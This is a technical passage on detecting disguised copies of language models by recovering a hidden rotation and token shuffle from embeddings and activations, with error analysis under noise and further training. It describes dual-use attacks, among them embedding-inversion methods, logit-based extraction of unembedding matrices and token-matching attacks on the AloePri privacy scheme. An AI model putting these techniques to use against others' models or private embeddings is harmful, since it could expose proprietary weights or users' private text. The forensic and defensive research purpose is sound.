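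Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who has no pairs, only a separate sample from the same population. That attacker matches the principal axes of the two datasets (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, second most and so on) and then chooses a sign for each axis. The number of sign combinations doubles with every dimension. The paper's examples had two and three dimensions, but at d = 4,096 trying every combination is infeasible. Probe text makes this search unnecessary because it supplies the pairs.

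### Why real activations need more text

The minimum assumes exact pairs. In practice, rounding adds errors to them, as do compression and further training if the developer used them. Suppose these errors are random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let λᵢ be the sum of squares of the source rows' components along their i-th principal direction. When the noise is small, the estimate is off by a random angle in the plane of directions i and j, with variance σ²/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

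This formula explains what goes wrong with real activations, which have most of their variance in a small share of the directions. If two directions each have a ten-thousandth of the average variance, the angle between them is 100 times as uncertain as the angle between two average directions, and the examiner would need 10,000 times as many rows to compensate. A weak direction is still easy to tell from a strong one, since λᵢ + λⱼ is large if either of them is. The estimate is therefore accurate for the strong directions but scrambles the weak ones among themselves. This scrambling hardly affects how well the estimate predicts activations, but weight matrices also read from the weak directions, and there the unrotated weights will look wrong.

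Neighbouring tokens are correlated, which is another reason to use more text. Positions in the same passage share a topic and much of their context, so 512 consecutive positions carry less information than 512 positions from unrelated texts. The eigenvalues λᵢ reflect this correlation but the row count doesn't, so the examiner should look at the eigenvalues.

Some rows are also far too long. In many models, the vectors at the first position and at some punctuation marks have very large values in a few coordinates. A row 100 times as long as the others counts as much as 10,000 of them. If its noise is also 100 times as large, as it would be with rounding errors, it adds 10,000 times as much noise to M as an ordinary row.

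There are a few ways to deal with this, and each has a cost.

- **Dropping rows.** Leaving out the first position of each text costs almost nothing, because those rows are repeats. The examiner can also leave out any row whose length is far above the median. In an exact copy the same rows stand out in both models.
- **Normalizing rows.** The examiner can scale every row to length 1, as with the embedding rows. This discards little of importance, since the model's own RMSNorm does the same before each layer reads the stream. But the rows may still all point in similar directions.
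- **Whitening.** Whitening rescales the principal directions so that they all have equal variance. Each table is multiplied by the inverse square root of its own XᵀX or YᵀY. For an exact copy, the whitened tables are still related by Q.

The examiner can't deal with outlier coordinates by deleting them. Coordinate 100 of the source model is a mixture of all 4,096 coordinates in the suspect, so there is no matching column to delete.

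When one model is a rotated copy of the other and the noise is small and equal in all coordinates, whitening the activations never makes the estimated rotation more accurate, and it can increase the error by up to a factor of √2. If a direction is so weak that it contains mostly noise, whitening makes that noise as large as everything else. *StateBridge* uses whitening so that a few high-variance directions don't dominate the fit, but it maps a model's final hidden states onto its input embeddings. Those two sets of vectors are stretched differently, and whitening removes that difference, which a rotated copy doesn't have.

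Whitening also makes any two models, related or not, appear to fit perfectly when there are exactly d rows. The two whitened tables are then square orthogonal matrices, and some rotation always takes one exactly onto the other. Plain Procrustes on normalized rows is the better default, and an examiner who does whiten should use many more than d rows.

### Choosing the probe text

The examiner needs rows that point in many directions, so the best probe text is many short passages that have little in common, such as text in several languages, code, tables, dialogue, poetry and lists of rare words. A few hundred passages of 100 tokens are better than a few long documents with the same total length.

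The choice of layer matters too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) aligned nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, fitting one rotation per pair of models at each of seven points in the residual stream. Alignment was worst before the first layer, where McCann found that the activations had extremely low rank. There, every occurrence of a token has the same vector, so a passage contributes only as many distinct rows as it has distinct tokens. After a few layers, the vectors also depend on context.

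The examiner should choose the text after receiving the model, because a developer who knew the passages in advance could train the suspect model to process them differently.

### What more rows buy

Li shows that the error of the Procrustes estimate shrinks in proportion to σ√(d/n) when n is at least some constant multiple of d. This scaling does not hold at n = d, because a square table of random rows nearly always has a few directions with almost no variance. In Li's simulation with three dimensions, the error fell from 0.089 with three pairs to 0.012 with 64, a factor of 7.4. The square-root scaling alone would give a factor of 4.6.

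The formula for the angles gives an estimate for larger tables. The figures below assume d = 4,096, random rows with the same variance in every direction, and noise 1 percent as long as a typical row. The third column gives the distance between where the estimated rotation sends a typical vector and where the true rotation sends it, as a share of the vector's length. The last column gives the squared error that inaccuracy in the estimated rotation adds on new rows, relative to the error that noise in those rows would cause even with the true rotation.

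| Rows | Texts of 512 tokens | Error in a rotated vector | Added to the unavoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4,096 | 8 | about 2.3% | about 530% |
| 2d = 8,192 | 16 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 8d = 32,768 | 64 | 0.26% | 7% |

Going from d to 2d rows reduces the error to about a quarter. After that, the error follows the square-root rule, so four times as many rows roughly halve it. With ideal rows, 2d would often be enough. Real activations are less varied, so 8d is a more sensible starting point, and it still takes only 64 texts.

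### When to stop

The examiner can't know in advance how uneven the activations are, so they keep adding text until the fit stops improving. They first set aside some whole passages for testing, because positions within a passage are too similar for some to be a fair test of a fit that used the others. They estimate Q from d rows, then 2d, 4d and so on. Each time, they measure the error ‖XQ̂ − Y‖²/‖Y‖² on the held-out passages and plot it against the number of rows. They can stop when doubling the text no longer noticeably lowers the error.

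For an exact copy, the error curve drops to rounding error as soon as the rows span all d dimensions. If the curve flattens out well above rounding error, the remaining error comes from a real difference between the models, such as further training, and running more text won't remove it.

The held-out error can flatten before the examiner has recovered the weak directions, because they make up so little of the held-out activations. To test them, the examiner can split the probe text in half, estimate Q from each half, and compute the normalized trace between the two estimates. If the held-out error is flat but the trace is clearly below 1, the weak directions are still unresolved.

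### How many pairs others have used

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) plotted this kind of curve for text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search. It aligned seven public models in pairs, using documents embedded by both models, and then measured how well queries embedded by one model retrieved documents embedded by the other. Across the 21 pairs, performance levelled off after roughly 10,000 documents. That is 2.4 rows per dimension at d = 4,096, but the figure is only a rough guide for the examiner, because search results can stop improving before the weak directions are accurate.

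They also proved a bound that is useful when the examiner has too few rows to estimate Q. If the inner products between the rows of one table differ from those of the other by a root-mean-square amount δ, some rotation aligns the rows with an average squared error of at most δ√(2d). For a rotated copy, δ is zero. The examiner can compare inner products without computing Q, and 100 positions already give 4,950 pairs. At d = 4,096 the bound is about 90δ, so it is informative only if δ is very small. In their experiments, the distances stayed well below the bound.

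Others have simply chosen a large number of rows. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) aligned models of different sizes to a 12-billion-parameter model with d = 5,120, using activations from 26,074 sequences, or about five rows per dimension. For Pythia-70m, where d is 512, McCann used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or up to 128 rows per dimension.

Attacks on embedding databases can use far fewer pairs. The attacker has stolen the vectors of private texts and wants to reconstruct the texts. *ALGEN* (2025) fits an ordinary linear map from the stolen vectors to those of the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a text generator to turn the mapped vectors into words. With 30 pairs, the reconstructions scored above 20 on Rouge-L, which measures how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. As with the four known records, this is much easier than recovering the matrix, because the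 generator is trained to write sentences and can produce a similar text from a vector that is only roughly right.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), a single rotation aligned hidden states between language models that had each been trained on one language. It raised the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation from 0.2 percent to 88.7 percent, although the mean squared error only fell from 2.258 to 0.689, nearly a third of its original value. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks had lower squared errors but found the correct neighbour less often, which supports restricting the fit to orthogonal matrices. But neither these models nor McCann's were copies of each other, so a good match between activations is weaker evidence of copying than it appears.

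There seems to be no published experiment that hides a known rotation in a large language model and measures how much text it takes to recover it from activations. The closest is *Privacy from Symmetry*, in which a server computes on a user's rotated hidden states and has a public model similar to the user's own. If the server learned some of the user's text, it could run that text through the public model, pair the resulting hidden states with the rotated ones, and compute the polar factor to estimate the rotation. The paper acknowledges that known text may allow stronger attacks than the ones it tested. The user's private fine-tuning would add noise to the pairs, and the amount of noise would determine whether the attack works.

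### When only the outputs are available

An examiner who sees only logits can't estimate Q, because the rotation doesn't change them. But if two models' logits agree to within rounding error on a wide range of text, that is strong evidence that they are the same model, even without an estimate of Q.

A table of logits with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token has rank only d. The rank reveals the model's width, and a singular value decomposition gives the folded unembedding up to an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix. In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this to extract the unembedding matrices of two small OpenAI models up to such a matrix, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

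If the model uses RMSNorm, the examiner can narrow down the unknown matrix further. The normalized vectors passed to the unembedding all have the same length, so each position gives one equation for the matrix. At d = 4,096, solving for it takes about 8.4 million positions with complete logits. This determines the matrix only up to an orthogonal matrix, so the examiner still doesn't have Q.

Text-embedding models, by contrast, output the vector itself. If that vector is an average of the final residual stream, a rotated copy returns rotated vectors, and about d varied texts are enough to recover Q. Anyone who can query the model can collect these pairs of texts and vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack by Kim and colleagues that needs no stolen pairs for this reason. It generates candidate sentences, queries the target model with them, and uses the returned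 vectors to update a linear map between its own embedding space and the target's.

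## Pairing the tokens when the vocabulary is reordered or the tokenizer is replaced

Both ways of estimating Q need paired rows, and so far the tokenizer has supplied them. A disguiser can make that harder at almost no cost by renumbering the tokens. They shuffle the rows of the embedding table, shuffle the unembedding rows in the same order, and change the numbers in the tokenizer file to match. The model works as before, and its embedding table is now

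E' = PEQ,

where P is a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders rows.

### What a wrong pairing does to the estimate

If the examiner overlooks the shuffle and pairs row i with row i, the product of the two tables is M = EᵀPEQ. With correct pairs, the method recovers Q because EᵀE is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. EᵀPE generally has neither property, so the polar factor of M is an orthogonal matrix other than Q.

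In the two-dimensional example, swapping the first two rows of E' gives the rows (−1.6, 1.2), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, 1.4). Then M = [[−1.8, 2.6], [1, 3]], and the best fit is the reflection [[−0.8, 0.6], [0.6, 0.8]], with a squared error of 2. The true Q has a squared error of 10 with this incorrect pairing, so an examiner who chose the matrix with the smaller error would choose the wrong one.

When the tokens are mismatched, the rotation estimated from a full vocabulary is close to a random draw. Zhang and Goldstein prove that if one table holds independent Gaussian numbers and the other has full column rank, the polar factor is Haar-random, meaning that every orthogonal matrix is equally likely. Shuffled tables behave in nearly the same way, except that a mismatched fit may still get the direction of the average row right, because that average does not depend on row order.

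A rotation fitted to wrongly paired rows will also seem to fit a little. For random rows at d = 4,096, the best rotation onto randomly chosen partners lowers the squared error, compared with no alignment, by about 15 percent with 128,256 rows and about 30 percent with 32,000. The improvement disappears on held-out rows, so testing on them reveals the mistake.

A few mispaired rows have little effect on the estimated rotation. If a tenth of the 128,256 rows have the wrong partner, the rotation misplaces a typical vector by about 4 percent of its length. The examiner can then identify the mispaired rows by their poor fit, drop them, and solve again.

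### Matching the token strings

A tokenizer file lists the string that belongs to each token number. If the examiner has both files, they can recover P by matching each string in the suspect's file to the same string in the source's file and pairing the two rows. Falsifying the suspect's file would not help the disguiser much, because anyone who used it to run the model on ordinary text would get nonsense.

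Some details can spoil the lookup, especially if the disguiser has also converted the file to another format.

- **Space markers.** Most tokenizers attach a space to the start of the following word, and they write that space in different ways. The files of GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen and GPT-NeoX use a capital G with a dot above it, while Llama 2's file uses a character that looks like an underscore. The examiner should convert every string to the bytes it stands for. Simply deleting the markers would merge "the" with " the", which are different tokens with different embeddings.
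- **Byte tokens.** The GPT-2 family of tokenizers writes each byte as a printable character, so an accented letter appears in the file as two unrelated symbols. Llama 2 has 256 extra tokens for single bytes, which it uses for characters that its vocabulary lacks. The token for the byte of "A" and the ordinary token "A" decode to the same text, so the examiner has to pair byte tokens with byte tokens.
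- **Special tokens.** Markers for the start of a text or a change of speaker often have different names in different files. The examiner can pair them by function or leave them out, since a few rows make no difference.
- **Padding rows.** The file has no strings for these rows, such as the 271 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. After a shuffle they can be anywhere in the table, but the examiner can recognize them by their missing strings and skip them.

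Reordering the rows of E' by the recovered P turns the problem back into the ordinary one.

### Matching rows without any strings

Sometimes there is no tokenizer file. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system that creates this situation on purpose. A client shuffles the vocabulary of a public model, disguises the weights and sends the result to a cloud server. The client keeps the token mapping secret, so the server processes only scrambled text. A server operator who knows the public model would have to pair its tokens with the shuffled ones without strings to compare.

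We can pair the rows by comparing quantities that a rotation does not change, the simplest of which is length. The three rows in the example have lengths 1, 2 and √2 before and after the rotation, so sorting both tables by length pairs them correctly.

Row length alone is not enough to pair the tokens of a large vocabulary, so the examiner needs more quantities per row. If a disguiser stores the rotated table in the 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding changes the length of a row of 4,096 numbers by about 4 parts in 100,000. If 128,256 lengths are spread evenly over a twofold range, each token will have a dozen or more others within that margin of its length.

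Let C = EᵀE and C' = E'ᵀE'. The permutation cancels, because PᵀP = I:

C' = QᵀEᵀPᵀPEQ = QᵀCQ.

For a row e of E and its counterpart e' = eQ, and any whole number k,

e'C'ᵏe'ᵀ = eQ(QᵀCQ)ᵏQᵀeᵀ = eCᵏeᵀ.

So eCᵏeᵀ has the same value in both tables for every k. For k = 0 it is the squared length. For k = 1 it is the sum of the row's squared inner products with every row in the table, which measures how closely the token resembles the rest of the vocabulary.

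These numbers are useful only if the eigenvalues of C differ. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* that when the rows are random Gaussian and far outnumber the dimensions, all the eigenvalues lie close to the number of rows n. Each higher power then only multiplies the previous one by about n and adds almost no new information. Real embedding tables have much more uneven eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate when k is large, and only the first few powers are useful.

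Multiplying the embedding matrix by a weight matrix gives many more numbers per token. If W is a folded reading matrix and W' = WQ is its rotated copy, then E'W'ᵀ = PEQQᵀWᵀ = PEWᵀ. With the gate matrix of the first MLP, each token gets one number per neuron, typically more than 10,000. The disguiser may have reordered the neurons, but the examiner can sort each row and compare the sorted lists.

Lin and colleagues tested an attack that sorts and matches weights in this way against AloePri, which adds random noise to the embeddings. When the noise was half as large as the embedding entries, the attack recovered over 30 percent of the tokens. At the recommended setting, where the noise is as large as the entries, it recovered 25 percent on Qwen3-14B, 13.5 percent on Qwen2.5-14B and under 3 percent on Llama 3 8B. AloePri's hidden matrix is also not exactly orthogonal. A copy that someone has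 only shuffled and rotated has neither protection, so the same matching should work far better on it.

Pairing the tokens is much easier if the examiner already knows a few of them. Suppose the examiner can identify the rows for 200 tokens in both models, perhaps digits and single letters. Any other row has the same inner products with those 200 rows in both models, which gives 200 numbers in a known order to match that row by. Niu and colleagues use the same idea to complete a partial matching, although their proof assumes that nearly all the rows already have partners.

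Usage statistics are less reliable than strings for pairing tokens. Lin and colleagues tried to identify tokens by how often they appeared in the scrambled traffic, using a different part of the same dataset as a reference. The right token was among the attacker's top 100 guesses only 16.5 percent of the time.

Some rows have identical embeddings, so none of these methods can tell them apart. Swapping two such rows leaves M unchanged, so pairing them wrongly does not affect the estimate of Q.

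### Finding Q without pairing any rows

There is also a way to get Q from C and C' directly. Write C = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the principal axes of the source table and Λ holds the eigenvalues. Then

C' = QᵀCQ = (QᵀV)Λ(QᵀV)ᵀ,

so the principal axes of the suspect's table are the columns of QᵀV. If all the eigenvalues are different, sorting them pairs each axis with its counterpart. What remains unknown is the sign of each axis, because v and −v are equally valid eigenvectors. So the software returns V' = QᵀVD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, and

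V D V'ᵀ = V D D VᵀQ = Q.

To find D, the examiner projects every row onto each axis. The projections onto axis i form column i of EV in the source and column i of E'V' = PEVD in the suspect. These two columns hold the same numbers in a different order, possibly with all the signs reversed. The sum of a column's cubed entries, a measure of skewness, does not depend on their order and changes sign when they do. If the two columns' sums have the same sign, the i-th diagonal entry of D is 1, and otherwise it is −1.

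In the shuffled example, C = [[2, 1], [1, 5]] and C' = [[2.96, −1.72], [−1.72, 4.04]]. Both have eigenvalues 5.30 and 1.70. The projections of the source rows onto the weaker axis are 0.96, −0.58 and 0.67, and their cubes sum to 0.98. If the software returned the suspect's weaker axis with the opposite sign, the cubes of the suspect's projections would sum to −0.98, and the corresponding entry of D would be −1. With the signs fixed, V D V'ᵀ gives [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]], which is Q.

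Skewness determines each sign separately, so the examiner makes 4,096 easy decisions, whereas Liu and colleagues' attacker tried every combination of signs. Because both tables contain the same tokens, the projections' sum of cubes is the same in both apart from its sign, and it is rarely exactly zero even when the projections look symmetric. If the noise is 1 percent as large as the projections, about one sign in 200 comes out wrong in the unfavourable case of Gaussian projections.

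### Where this method breaks

The method is weakest when two eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal. If they are equal, rotating their axes within the plane they span gives equally valid eigenvectors, so C and C' don't determine the angle. If they are nearly equal, a little noise rotates the axes by a large angle.

Compared with a fit on correctly paired rows, the typical error angle in the plane of axes i and j, whose eigenvalues are λᵢ and λⱼ, is larger by a factor of

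(λᵢ + λⱼ) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|.

For two eigenvalues that differ by 1 percent, the factor is about 200. If 4,096 eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range, neighbouring ones differ by 0.17 percent, and the factor is about 1,200.

The size of the resulting error depends on the noise. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a copy rounded to bfloat16, it is well under a degree for an axis of average variance and a few degrees for the weakest. If further training has changed the entries by 10 percent, neighbouring axes are thoroughly mixed, and the examiner can estimate Q only roughly.

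Other weights can help. Any folded reading matrix W satisfies W'ᵀW' = QᵀWᵀWQ, even if the disguiser has reordered the neurons or applied an extra rotation inside the layer. The products WᵀW have different eigenvalues from C, so two axes that are hard to separate using one matrix may be easy to separate using another. These products do not depend on the vocabulary either, but the examiner still needs something like the embedding projections to fix the signs.

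### Improving a rough estimate by alternating

A rough Q is still valuable, because it makes the rows easier to pair. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, put both unknowns into one problem:

minimize ‖XQ − PY‖² over all orthogonal Q and all permutations P,

where X and Y are the two tables. If Q is fixed, finding the best P is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. If P is fixed, finding the best Q is the Procrustes problem. The natural approach is to alternate between the two:

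1. Rotate the source table by the current estimate of Q.
2. Pair rows that are each other's nearest neighbours in the two tables.
3. Compute the polar factor from those pairs.
4. Repeat until the pairing stops changing.

Pairing two rows only when each is the other's nearest neighbour prevents a few central rows from being matched to hundreds of others. Comparing every row of one model with every row of the other takes about 67 trillion multiplications for 128,256 tokens at d = 4,096, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. Finding an exact one-to-one assignment would be much slower, and it is unnecessary for a near-exact copy because each row's correct partner is almost at distance zero.

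The result depends heavily on the starting point. Grave and colleagues warn that alternating quickly gets stuck at a bad solution, even on small problems. They tested a stochastic version on pairs of English word embeddings and measured the share of less common words (ranks 5,000 to 10,000) that it matched correctly. With a random start, it matched 70% when the two sets were trained on the same text with different random seeds, and 39% when the window sizes also differed. Starting from the solution of an easier, convex version of the problem raised these scores to 100% and 98.7%.

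The convex version compares the inner products within each table and lets each row match several others fractionally. It is too slow for a whole vocabulary, so Grave and colleagues ran it on 2,000 words. With two sets of word vectors trained on different text, the convex step alone scored 0.97 on the first 2,000 words, which the training software had sorted by frequency, and 0.23 on a random 2,000. A shuffled vocabulary has no frequency order, so an examiner can instead choose comparable subsets by taking the 2,000 longest rows from each table, or skip the convex problem and start from the principal axes.

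Their main algorithm works on small random batches from each table, which is questionable here. Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024) object in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* that batches much smaller than √n probably have no token in common, so matching them reveals little about P. For 128,256 tokens, √n is 358, and two batches of 500 share about two tokens on average. Even and colleagues' Ping-Pong algorithm uses the full tables instead and solves each half of the problem exactly. It usually matched more points correctly in small simulations, such as 200 points in 60 dimensions.

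The algorithm matched nearly all the words even though these word embeddings came from separate training runs. Pairing two vocabularies without labels therefore does not by itself show that one model is a copy of the other.

### How much noise unlabelled matching can survive

Without noise or symmetries in the table, the shuffled and rotated rows determine both P and Q. *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance* (2025) treats two sets of points as equivalent if they differ only by a relabelling and a rotation or reflection. Theory for the noisy case mostly assumes Gaussian rows. Each suspect row is ρ times a rotated source row plus √(1 − ρ²) times independent noise, so ρ = 1 gives an exact rotated copy and ρ = 0 gives an unrelated table.

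If the rotation Q is known, matching the rows is easy. According to *The broken sample problem revisited* (2025), the threshold for pairing every row correctly is ρ²d = 4 log n when d is large compared with log n. For 128,256 tokens at d = 4,096, that is a correlation ρ of only 0.11, so almost any usable estimate of Q is enough to start pairing rows. A proof by Even and colleagues shows that a good estimate of the permutation P gives a good estimate of Q and vice versa, but they could not prove that repeatedly alternating between the two keeps improving the result.

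The problem is hardest when neither the pairing nor the rotation is known. Until recently, the known fast methods for high-dimensional data had guarantees only for correlations extremely close to 1. Niu and colleagues found one that recovers the whole permutation whenever ρ² exceeds about 0.58, as long as d is at least a certain power of log n. It gives each row a signature by summing products of table entries along tree-shaped patterns, chosen so that averaging over the unknown rotation leaves a positive remainder. They also show that an exhaustive search would succeed at far lower correlations, once ρ² exceeds a constant times the larger of (log n)/d and √((log n)/n). Here the larger term is about 0.01.

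The gap between 0.58 and 0.01 may be due more to the method than to the difficulty of the problem. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works at any fixed positive correlation when the observer sees only a graph built from the points, which is less information than an examiner with both tables has. But the running time grows steeply as the correlation falls, and neither algorithm looks practical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

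Gaussian rows are an unfavourable case because their principal axes all have similar variance. Real embedding tables vary more in some directions than in others and have rows of different lengths, and the methods above exploit both properties. These results therefore leave open whether simple methods work on real models.

### Fitting on the tokens two vocabularies share

If a developer replaces the tokenizer, the new vocabulary has different tokens, so the developer must train a new embedding table, and P no longer describes the relationship between the tables. Some strings still appear in both vocabularies, such as single characters, common words and endings like "-tion". Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, computes the polar factor using only the rows for these shared strings in both tables.

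This works only if the new embeddings end up in the old coordinates. They should, because the layers still read the residual stream in those coordinates, so training pushes the new row for "take" towards a vector the old layers can use, which is likely to resemble the old row.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where d = 896. They replaced its tied embedding table with zeros, switched to GPT-NeoX's 50,277-token vocabulary (padded to 50,304 rows), and kept all the other weights. They then trained the whole model on 12.05 billion tokens of web text, with a learning rate that decayed from 10⁻⁴ to zero. The fit needs at least 896 shared strings, one per dimension, and the two vocabularies can share at most 50,277, or about 56 per dimension.

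They did not apply a secret rotation, so the correct answer was the identity matrix. At each checkpoint, they ran MDIR and recorded the trace, which is the sum of the polar factor's entries that the best permutation picks out and can be at most 896. They also counted how many of the 896 coordinates (channels) the permutation put in the right place.

| Training tokens (billions) | Trace | Trace / 896 | Coordinates matched |
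|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 0.105 | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 0.200 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 0.284 | 896 |
| 6.55 | 296.1 | 0.330 | 896 |
| 8.19 | 316.8 | 0.354 | 896 |
| 9.83 | 324.3 | 0.362 | 896 |
| 11.47 | 325.8 | 0.364 | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 0.364 | 896 |

At 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was no larger than the best permutation would give for a random orthogonal matrix, and MDIR's test did not find it significant. But 110 coordinates were already in the right place, compared with about one expected by chance. In a real case, an examiner wouldn't know the right order and so couldn't count these matches. By 3.28 billion tokens, the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

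The trace levelled off near 326, but the learning rate was approaching zero by then, so the experiment does not show whether longer training would have raised the trace further. The experiment was also a single run on a small model.

### Why 0.36 is enough for a permutation and too little for a rotation

In the final model, the correct entry in each row of the polar factor averages 0.36. Since each row has length 1, the other 895 entries are typically about 0.03 in size. The correct entry is about 12 times as large as a typical wrong one, so choosing the largest entry in each row would usually find it. Replacing the polar factor with the permutation then removes all the remaining error.

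That last step is impossible if the disguiser used a general rotation. If the retrained table had been multiplied by a secret rotation Q, the polar factor would be the old one times Q, so the normalized trace between the estimate and the truth would still be 0.36. But the correct matrix would no longer consist of zeros and ones, so the examiner could not recover it by rounding the estimate.

With a normalized trace of only 0.36, the estimate is too inaccurate for the examiner to use it to unrotate the layers. On average, it sends a randomly chosen vector about 69 degrees away from the right direction, and misses the correct point by 1.13 times the vector's length. The estimate is probably better in the strong directions, which dominate the fit, and worse in the weak ones. It is still good evidence of some relationship between the models.

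### Pairing activations at word endings

The layers have changed less than the embeddings, so activations are a better source of paired rows. The usual method requires both models to read the same tokens. Models with different tokenizers can't do this, but they can still read the same text.

1. Tokenize each passage with each model's own tokenizer, and record the byte at which every token ends.
2. Find the word endings where a token ends in both versions. If one tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization" and the other into "token", "iz" and "ation", both versions have a token ending at the final "n".
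3. Record the residual stream at those positions in both models, at the same layers.
4. Centre and scale the tables, then compute the polar factor as before.

At such a position, both models have processed the same text but may have split it into different pieces, so the choice of layer matters. Before the first layer, the stream contains only the last piece, "ization" in one model and "ation" in the other. In the middle layers, attention has had a chance to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Near the end, the stream depends increasingly on the next token to be predicted, and the two vocabularies may divide the next word differently. The middle layers are therefore the best place to pair activations.

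Word endings are safer to pair than other shared boundaries. Two tokenizers may both split "tokenization" after "token", but one of them might use a single token for the whole word in a different context, and a model's representation of half a word depends on how its tokenizer usually completes it. Numbers and unusual punctuation are worth leaving out for the same reason. The first word of each passage is also worth leaving out, because some models put a start token before it and others don't.

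This requires only a little extra text. English has about three words for every four tokens, so a 512-token passage gives roughly 380 pairs. To collect 8d = 32,768 rows at d = 4,096, the examiner needs about 85 passages, compared with 64 when the tokenizers match.

The pairs are noisier than those from identical tokens, because the two models split the preceding text differently and the token positions differ. No published experiment seems to measure how much this reduces accuracy on a rotated model. An examiner can estimate the loss in advance by training new embeddings for the source model with another tokenizer, applying a known rotation and checking how well the method recovers it.

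The shared-token embeddings can serve as a held-out test because the activation estimate doesn't use them. If the estimate is right, it should map the source's rows for "take" and "-tion" closer to the suspect's rows for the same strings than to the suspect's other rows.

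## How noise, quantization and further training blur the recovered rotation

Even when the examiner has paired every row correctly, the suspect's table is rarely an exact rotation of the source's. The developer may have stored the numbers with fewer digits, added noise on purpose or trained the model further. The simplest model of such changes adds a random number to every entry of the rotated table:

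E' = EQ + N.

The entries of N are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The effect of the noise depends on s/t, where t is the root-mean-square entry of E. If s/t = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the embeddings.

### From noise in the table to error in the rotation

The examiner computes M = EᵀE' = EᵀEQ + EᵀN. Take the singular value decomposition E = LAPᵀ, where the diagonal matrix A holds the singular values a₁, …, a_d. Undoing the true rotation and switching to E's principal axes turns M into

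PᵀMQᵀP = A² + AG, with G = LᵀNQᵀP.

G is a d-by-d noise matrix. L has orthonormal columns, and Q and P are orthogonal, so the entries of G are still uncorrelated with standard deviation s.

Without noise, the polar factor of A² is the identity. With a little noise it is I + K, where K is small. An orthogonal matrix this close to the identity must have K_ji = −K_ij to first order, and K_ij is the angle by which the estimate is off in the plane of axes i and j. Writing the matrix as a rotation times a symmetric stretch gives

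A² + AG = (I + K)(A² + D),

where D is small and symmetric. Dropping products of small terms leaves AG = KA² + D. The entries in positions (i, j) and (j, i) are

aᵢG_ij = K_ij aⱼ² + D_ij and aⱼG_ji = −K_ij aᵢ² + D_ij.

Subtracting the second from the first removes D:

K_ij = (aᵢG_ij − aⱼG_ji) / (aᵢ² + aⱼ²).

The numerator has variance s²(aᵢ² + aⱼ²), so K_ij has variance s²/(aᵢ² + aⱼ²). This is the variance used earlier for activations, with λᵢ = aᵢ². Adding up all the entries of K gives the expected squared error of the estimate:

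‖Q̂ − Q‖² ≈ the sum of s²/(aᵢ² + aⱼ²) over all i ≠ j.

The two-dimensional example has only one plane, and a₁² + a₂² = 7. With s = 0.1, the typical error is 0.1/√7 = 0.038 radians, or 2.2 degrees. If noise changes only the first entry of the last disguised row, from −0.2 to −0.1, the trace to maximize becomes 4.3a + 5.5b instead of 4.2a + 5.6b, and the best fit moves 1.1 degrees away from Q.

If all the singular values are equal, each aᵢ² is nt², where n is the number of rows, and the sum becomes

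d(d−1)s² / (2nt²).

Dividing by d and taking the square root gives the typical error in a rotated vector as a share of its length, (s/t)√((d−1)/2n). For d = 4,096, n = 128,256 and s/t = 0.1, this is 1.3 percent. The error is smaller than the 10 percent noise in each row because the fit averages over 31 rows per dimension.

For a given t, the error is smallest when the singular values are equal. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range, the squared error is 2.6 times larger, and the 1.3 percent becomes 2.0 percent. A single weak axis adds little error, but many weak axes get mixed with one another, as with activations.

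### How this compares with published bounds

*An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (Levinson, Esteves and colleagues, 2020) covers the three-dimensional case for computer vision. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each entry of a 3-by-3 rotation matrix and takes the polar factor. The expected squared error is 3σ², matching the formula above when E is the 3-by-3 identity. Gram–Schmidt, which makes the columns perpendicular one after another, has twice the expected squared error. An examiner who starts from an ordinary regression should therefore not use Gram–Schmidt to make the result orthogonal.

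Li's rate, σ√(d/n), also agrees with the formula, which gives the constant as 1/√2 for a typical vector. When the singular values are equal, the error is about twice as large in the worst direction as in a typical one.

Söderkvist (1993), in *Perturbation analysis of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, asked how far the solution can move in the worst case. If the original fit is exact and only E' changes, the first-order answer is

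√2 ‖N‖ / √(a²_{d−1} + a_d²),

where a_{d−1} and a_d are the two smallest singular values. The formula for K_ij leads to the same expression if all the noise goes into the plane of the two weakest axes, in the most damaging direction. Random noise spreads over millions of planes, and most of it changes no angle at all. With equal singular values, d = 4,096 and n = 128,256, the worst case is about eight times the expected error. The theorem also requires ‖N‖ to be smaller than √(a²_{d−1} + a_d²), which in this example means s/t below 2.2 percent. Söderkvist's bound grows if the original fit already has a large misfit, so two models that match poorly give a less stable estimate.

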